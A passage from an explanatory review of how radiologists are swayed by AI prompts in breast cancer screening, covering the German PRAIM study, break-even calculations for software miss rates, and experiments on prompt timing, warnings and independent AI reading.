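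Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists did not know the AI's results, so the study can't show whether missing prompts sway readers.

### The German study, and the cancers the software called normal

The most direct evidence on software misses in routine screening comes from PRAIM, a German study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

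The software, Vara MG, tagged the examinations that looked least suspicious as "normal" in the reader's worklist. For the most suspicious examinations, it showed an alert, called the safety net, only after the radiologist had judged the examination normal. The alert showed the suspicious region, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the viewer with AI. An examination went into the AI group if at least one of its two readers used that viewer. After adjustment for who had read the examination and how the software had rated it, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. Recall rates were about the same.

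The adjustment mattered because many radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. This would have badly biased the originally planned analysis, so the researchers replaced it. The adjusted figures held up in several checks, including a placebo comparison that found almost no effect where none should exist, but the study is still observational.

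In PRAIM, unlike the other practice studies, the software rated every examination, including those in the control group, whose readers did not use the viewer that displayed the ratings. The published counts therefore show how readers did on examinations tagged "normal", with and without the tag displayed. The rates below are calculated from those counts.

| Examinations that the software rated "normal" | AI group | Control group |
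|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The AI group found 20 cancers, fewer than the control group, despite having many more examinations. At the control group's rate, it would have found about 36. The AI group's detection rate was 0.55 times the control group's (rough 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.00), so chance could only just explain the difference.

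Reassurance from the "normal" tag could explain this, but the rest of the table doesn't fit that explanation well. Reassured readers should have recalled fewer women, but readers in the AI group recalled slightly more. The shortfall appears only at the biopsy stage. More likely, the two groups of women differed. The counts are not adjusted for which radiologists read the examinations, and a radiologist who spotted something worrying on a "normal" examination had a reason to open it in the other software, which at first had better zoom. That would have moved cancers from the AI group into the control group. However, in 59% of the AI group's examinations only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, which would tend to hide any effect of the tag.

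Readers spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. That is a sensible use of time, but across both groups, readers found a cancer in only one of about 5,800 tagged examinations, and Wolfe worries about this kind of rarity.

Data on interval cancers should settle much of this question. If the tag caused readers to miss 16 cancers, many of them should be diagnosed within a few years, and tagged examinations in the AI group should have more interval cancers than those in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had not collected these data when they published, but planned to do so after two to three years of follow-up.

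Even in the worst case, the losses are small compared with the gains. Radiologists saw the safety net alert on 2,233 examinations and accepted it on 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, since a second reader might have caught some, but a second reader would have had to catch 188 of them to reduce the gain to 16, the worst-case loss.

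The researchers also calculated the detection rate if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". It would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%. If readers had trusted the tag completely, they would have missed only 20 more cancers, the ones they found in spite of it.

### When does a net benefit outweigh the misses?

Whether AI raises sensitivity depends on three quantities. Let *m* be the share of cancers that the software misses, *g* the gain in readers' sensitivity on the cancers it marks, and *l* the loss on the cancers it misses. Then:

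change in sensitivity = (1 − m) × g − m × l

The change is positive only if

m < g ÷ (g + l)

The British trial's record of individual cancer features provides a check on the formula. CAD failed to prompt 34 of 82 features correctly (41%). Readers' suspicion rose by 2.0 points on the correctly prompted features and fell by 3.7 on the rest. The miss rate was above the break-even rate of 35% (2.0 ÷ 5.7), so the formula predicts slight harm from CAD, with a change of −0.4 points. This matches the published figure.

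No such matched set of numbers exists for deep-learning systems. If the gain is 5 points, roughly the average rise in sensitivity in the Dutch eye-tracking study, and the loss is 32 points, the full Nottingham fall, the software must miss fewer than 13.5% of cancers (0.05 ÷ 0.37) for a net benefit. The next table gives the break-even miss rate for other values. A loss of 11 points is the rough estimate for Nottingham after allowing for stricter reading in the second round, and 4 points is close to the British feature-level result.

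| Loss on missed cancers | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 5 points | Gain of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 points | 5.9% | 13.5% | 23.8% |
| 11 points | 15.4% | 31.3% | 47.6% |
| 4 points | 33.3% | 55.6% | 71.4% |

### How many cancers does the software miss?

Published miss rates range from under 2% to over half, mainly because researchers count different cancers and set different thresholds.

In the Norwegian comparison, Transpara 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

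Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, retrospectively studied 31,517 screening examinations (Hall, 2025: *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening*). If every rating above "low" counts as a detection, the Transpara software detected 94% of cancers on ordinary digital mammograms and 89.2% on tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices. That threshold is generous, since the software rated 42% of the ordinary mammograms above "low".

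Park, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings*, tested software on harder cases. They reviewed mammograms taken before diagnosis in 204 Korean women with breast cancer. Two radiologists judged that 67 of these showed a missed cancer or at least minimal signs of one. The software's sensitivity on the earlier mammograms was 67.2%, which corresponds to 45 of the 67.

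| Cancers | What counts as a miss | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| German, found at screening | Tagged "normal" | 1.6% (45 of 2,881) |
| Norwegian, found at screening, newer Transpara | Score below 10 | 6.5% |
| Norwegian, found at screening, older Transpara | Score below 10 | 12.9% |
| American, digital mammograms | Rated "low" | 6% |
| American, tomosynthesis | Rated "low" | 10.8% |
| Korean, mammograms at diagnosis | Not detected | 15.3% |
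| Korean, earlier mammograms with signs of cancer | Not detected | 32.8% |
| Norwegian interval cancers, either version | Score below 10 | about 55% |

Most interval cancers do not belong in the break-even rule because they left no sign on the earlier mammogram. The NHS figures imply that, per 1,000 women, readers find about 8 cancers and miss 0.6 visible ones that later appear as interval cancers. If software misses 6.5% to 12.9% of the cancers readers find and a third of the visible interval cancers, it misses 8% to 14% of all visible cancers. These rates are close to the illustrative break-even point of 13.5%, with newer software below it and older software slightly above.

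For a reader at the NHS minimum reading volume, who sees about 43 visible cancers a year, the newer software would then help find about 2 more cancers and cause about 1 extra miss. The older software would help find a little under 2 more and cause about 2 extra misses. No reader could notice such small numbers from one year to the next.

The Swedish trial used the older software, and sensitivity rose by 6.7 points instead of staying flat. Either the prompts helped readers by much more than 5 points or the software's misses hurt them by much less than 32. The rise probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because a trial counts every cancer found at screening as a success, including slow-growing ones that would not have caused trouble for years. The two-year total of screening and interval cancers was about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without it, although the randomised groups should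 have had almost the same number of cancers. But the AI group had fewer interval cancers, which is a good sign that the extra detections were not all slow-growing cancers.

The break-even rule treats the loss as fixed, but readers are likely to rely more on software that misses less. Chen and colleagues already suggest that radiologists can probably trust "low" ratings, because the missed cancers tended to be small. They add that this applies to annual screening. In England, however, a woman with a falsely reassuring result waits three years for her next screen.

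If readers trusted the software completely, they would no longer recall any of the cancers it missed, 71% of which the Nottingham readers recalled unaided. With the same 5-point gain, AI would still raise sensitivity if the software missed fewer than 6.6% of visible cancers (0.05 ÷ 0.76). The German "normal" tag is well below that limit, at least for cancers found at screening, but it achieves this by leaving 43% of examinations untagged. Newer Transpara, which misses about 8%, would be just above the limit.

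## What reduces the harm from wrong prompts?

Software that marked every cancer would remove most of the harm, but no current system does. Researchers have therefore tried changing when readers see prompts, what the prompts look like and what readers know about them. Several of their studies used untrained volunteers or chest X-rays, so the evidence for these remedies is weaker than the evidence for the harm.

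### Reading the mammogram first

When the FDA approved the ImageChecker in 1998, it assumed that radiologists would reduce the harm from wrong prompts by first reading each mammogram without CAD. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the agency has the same rule for digital mammography, and radiologists must not disregard a finding just because CAD has not marked it.

If readers obey both rules, software can cause false recalls but can't make them miss a cancer. The study by Freer and Ulissey shows how this should work. Radiologists found 41 of 49 lesions and CAD marked 40. CAD raised the number of cancers found by 19.5%, which matches the 8 lesions the radiologists had missed. CAD missed 9 lesions, but judging by these figures, the radiologists found all 9. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

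Both rules are hard to follow. Some readers in the British trial treated a missing mark as evidence against recall. In Milan, radiologists who had already made a correct decision changed it to match wrong advice in about a third of readings. The first look may also become less careful if the reader knows that help is coming. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow et al. in which people covered less of the image on the first look before CAD than when they read without CAD.

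A workstation could enforce the second rule by saving the reader's first decision and letting them add a recall but not withdraw one. This would also block useful changes of mind. When the Swedish readers changed a decision from positive to negative, the woman was healthy in about two-thirds of cases.

### Prompts with the image, on request or afterwards

Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, compared three ways of showing CAD marks in two experiments. Each had 20 participants, who were about 19 on average and had no previous training in reading mammograms. They practised on example cancers and then judged 1,000 images under each condition, including 100 into which Kunar had pasted a cancer. A red box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these, surrounded something else in 20 and was absent in the other 20. A quarter of the 900 normal images also had a box.

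The first experiment compared boxes shown with the image to boxes that participants could request after giving a first answer. With boxes on request, participants missed more cancers (32% vs. 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% vs. 30%). They requested boxes on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. The extra misses were mainly cancers that the software had marked correctly, so participants lost the help of correct boxes without clearly gaining protection from wrong ones.

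In the second experiment, all participants gave a first answer before seeing the boxes and could then change it. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared with the image, and false alarms did not differ significantly. The improvement came from incorrectly marked cancers. There was no significant difference on unmarked cancers, the kind on which British readers with and without CAD differed most.

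However, participants missed more of the correctly marked cancers when the boxes came after the image (11%) than when they came with it (6%). Kunar suggests that people may have stuck to their first answer. Participants spent about 1.3 seconds on the first look and 0.5 seconds on the second.

The better arrangement therefore depends on how often the software is right. Delaying the boxes reduces the total number of misses only if

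share of cancers correctly marked < reduction in misses on the other cancers ÷ (that reduction + 5 points)

The published averages imply a reduction of 14.5 points if they weight cancer types equally, or 27.5 points if they weight images equally. Delaying the boxes breaks even when they are right on 74% of cancers in the first case and 85% in the second. The boxes in the experiment were right on 60%, so delaying them helped. With software that marks 90% of cancers correctly, showing the boxes immediately might reduce misses. But readers might also rely more on software that is right more often, which would make its errors more harmful.

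Participants reported only whether an image contained a cancer, so anyone who accepted a misplaced box on a cancer image got credit for finding the cancer. This probably doesn't explain the advantage of delayed boxes, because people accepted false boxes on normal images about equally often in both conditions. A bigger limitation is that participants searched for copies of the same four cancers and spent about a second on each image. A screening radiologist takes about 30 seconds and has to recognise cancers of every shape.

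### Asking about one spot at a time

In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, a Dutch team (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2010) tried a different kind of on-request display with people who could already read mammograms. Their workstation hid each software mark unless the reader clicked on that spot as suspicious. The reader then saw the spot's outline and a score for how likely it was to be cancer.

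Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with mammogram-reading skills each read 120 cases with and without this system. Forty of the cases contained a malignant mass that the original screening readers had missed. The next table shows average sensitivity when readers recall no more than 10% of healthy women, as is typical in screening. The last column shows the sensitivity that a weighted average of the reader's and the software's scores for each spot would have achieved.

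| Readers | Without CAD | With CAD on request | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall improvement with CAD on request was statistically significant, and reading time hardly changed. Most of the gain came from the non-radiologists. One of the four radiologists did worse with the system, and as a group the radiologists would have done slightly better if the formula had combined the scores for them. Samulski and colleagues think readers need practice in weighing the software's scores.

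This design protects readers from many false marks. On average, they never clicked on about half of the software's 546 false marks, so those marks stayed hidden. It offers less protection when the software misses a cancer, because a reader who clicks on the cancer and sees no mark gets false reassurance about the spot that worried them. The software missed 7 of the 40 cancers, but the published averages combine these with the other 33, so they do not show whether readers dismissed the 7 more often.

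A later Dutch study, which Kunar also discusses, tested nine screening radiologists and three residents on 200 cases. Ordinary prompts, shown after readers had recorded their findings, did not change average accuracy, while marks on request improved it. This is the reverse of the Warwick result. Kunar points out that the Dutch test set contained many cancers and that her own participants rarely asked for help. The Dutch readers also clicked on a particular spot while still deciding about it, whereas the Warwick participants had to ask for all the marks after answering. The Dutch results are more relevant to radiologists, but neither team tested radiologists on a set where cancer is rare.

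### Warning people that the software can be wrong

The Warwick researchers also ran three experiments on warnings, each with 40 people who had no training in mammography. In each experiment, half the participants read a message about the benefits of CAD and half read one about its drawbacks.

In the first experiment, a mild statement that the marks could cause people to miss cancers made no difference. In the second, participants were told that the marks were often incorrect and that they should ignore them. They missed fewer incorrectly marked cancers and raised fewer false alarms on falsely marked images than people told to use the marks. They did no worse on correctly marked cancers, which suggests that they had not managed to ignore the marks completely.

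Half of the images in those two experiments contained a mass. The third experiment repeated the strong message with cancers in only 10% of images. The message still reduced false alarms but did not significantly reduce misses. Cancer is even rarer in screening, so this result is the most relevant of the three. It suggests that a warning would do more to prevent false recalls than missed cancers.

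None of the warnings clearly helped with unmarked cancers. A warning gives people a reason to doubt a box they can see, but it doesn't show them where to look when there is no box. The experiments also had no group without a message, so the difference in the second experiment could come partly from the instruction to use the marks, which may have made people rely on them more than usual.

A hospital cannot realistically buy software and then tell its radiologists to ignore it. Milder approaches have done little so far, since videos about AI's weaknesses had no significant effect on radiologists in the online experiment. Trained readers might respond better to specific information, such as which kinds of cancer a system tends to miss, but the Warwick messages were only general.

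### Boxes and records: evidence from chest X-rays

Heatmaps did not reduce errors in the online mammography experiment, though they may have done so in Milan. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler display on chest X-rays, along with the effect of keeping the AI's opinion on file. Six radiologists read the same 90 X-rays four times, first alone and then with simulated AI results. The analysis left out one radiologist who had not fully believed the cover story.

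The simulated AI labelled four lung cancers "normal". Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI. They missed 33.0% when the researchers said that the AI results would stay in the patient's file and 26.7% when they said that the results would be deleted, but this difference was not statistically significant. When the results stayed on file and the AI drew boxes around suspicious areas, radiologists missed 20.7%, significantly fewer than the 33.0% without boxes.

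The boxes could not have pointed to the missed cancers, because the AI drew boxes only on images it classified as abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved radiologists effort on those images, which left them more attention for the rest. But five radiologists judging four cancers made only 20 decisions per condition, so the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% is two or three decisions. The session with boxes also always came last, after the radiologists had seen the X-rays three times.

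Keeping the results on file significantly increased the false alarm rate, from 80.5% to 86.0%, on the eight cancer-free X-rays that the AI called abnormal. The researchers think radiologists are less willing to disagree with AI when there is a record of the disagreement. This reluctance could be greater in a hospital, where mistakes have legal consequences.

### Marking more places

Developers can lower the score at which software shows a prompt so that it misses fewer cancers, but it then shows more false prompts. In the interval-cancer study described in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked 10 of the 11 cancers classed as plain misses but also marked 82% of the normal cases.

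Even at that setting, the software left 9% of those cancers and 18% of normal cases unmarked, so the absence of marks only halved the odds of cancer. That estimate depends on a single unmarked cancer.

CAD also did little for the faintest cancers. Among women with cancer whose earlier mammogram showed only minimal signs of it, radiologists recalled 22.3% without CAD and 30.7% with it. But their recall rate for women without cancer rose almost as much, by 7 percentage points. The researchers calculated that recalling 20 to 25% of all the women at random would have found nearly as many of these faint cancers.

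Extra prompts also take time. Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, analysed 1,832 mammograms that ten American radiologists had read in ordinary practice with ImageChecker. Each additional mark was associated with a 4.35% longer reading time (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.9%), although the researchers had expected radiologists to start ignoring the marks when there were many. For a reader who spends 30 seconds on each of 5,000 cases a year, one extra mark per case would add just under two hours a year.

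A separate second look takes more time. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study by Khoo et al. in which film readers took 25 seconds per case without CAD and 45 seconds with it. At 5,000 cases a year, the extra 20 seconds per case add up to about 28 hours.

False prompts probably do more harm by affecting readers' decisions than by taking up their time. In the American experiment by Zheng et al., less accurate marks made radiologists miss more of the unmarked abnormalities, so lowering the software's threshold to prevent misses could also cause some. Showing the computed likelihood of cancer for each mark might help readers dismiss the weak ones, but when Gilbert and colleagues studied prompts whose size showed this likelihood, readers were also more likely to recall healthy women who had larger prompts. The prompts may not have caused these recalls, since readers might have found the same harmless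 spots suspicious anyway.

### Using the software as a separate reader

Software can't mislead a reader who doesn't see its output. A service could add AI as an independent third reader, as in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, or replace one of the two human readers with it.

The Nottingham results give a rough idea of how many of the cancers the software misses would be caught under each arrangement. Readers recalled 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it. The table's figures for pairs of readers are too high because they were calculated as if two readers' misses were unrelated, and readers tend to miss the same cancers.

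| Arrangement | Chance that at least one human reader flags the cancer |
|---|---|
| Two readers, both with prompts | 63% |
| Two readers, one with prompts and one without | 82% |
| Two readers without prompts, AI as a third reader | 92% |
| One reader without prompts, AI as the second reader | 71% |

For these cancers, replacing a human reader with AI is therefore only slightly safer than giving prompts to two readers, but adding AI as a third reader is much safer. The actual differences are probably smaller, because stricter reading in the second round may have caused part of the fall to 39%.

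Independent reading also moves some of the risk to arbitration. When a reader flags a cancer that the AI missed, the arbitrator may learn that the AI marked nothing and accept its result. Kunar proposes arbitration for the opposite problem, in which readers stick to their first answer despite a prompt. She suggests that clinics might refer a case to a third person for the final decision when a mark appears after the reader has judged the mammogram normal.

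### What professional bodies advise

Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on AI in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). They recommend that hospitals teach users about the limits and risks of AI, check its accuracy on their own patients before introducing it, and keep monitoring it afterwards in case its accuracy changes. They also ask for attention to interface design, because complex screens make AI less useful.

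The statement warns that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or too few to supervise the software. Staff shortages are also one reason for using AI in screening, so the services most eager to adopt it may be those where readers are most easily misled.

The advice covers all of radiology and is sensible, but the experiments so far give little reason to think that general education will prevent missed cancers. Monitoring a system's accuracy is not enough either, because readers can come to rely on the system more while its accuracy stays the same. Brady and colleagues' checks would also need to cover readers' decisions on cancers that the software missed.
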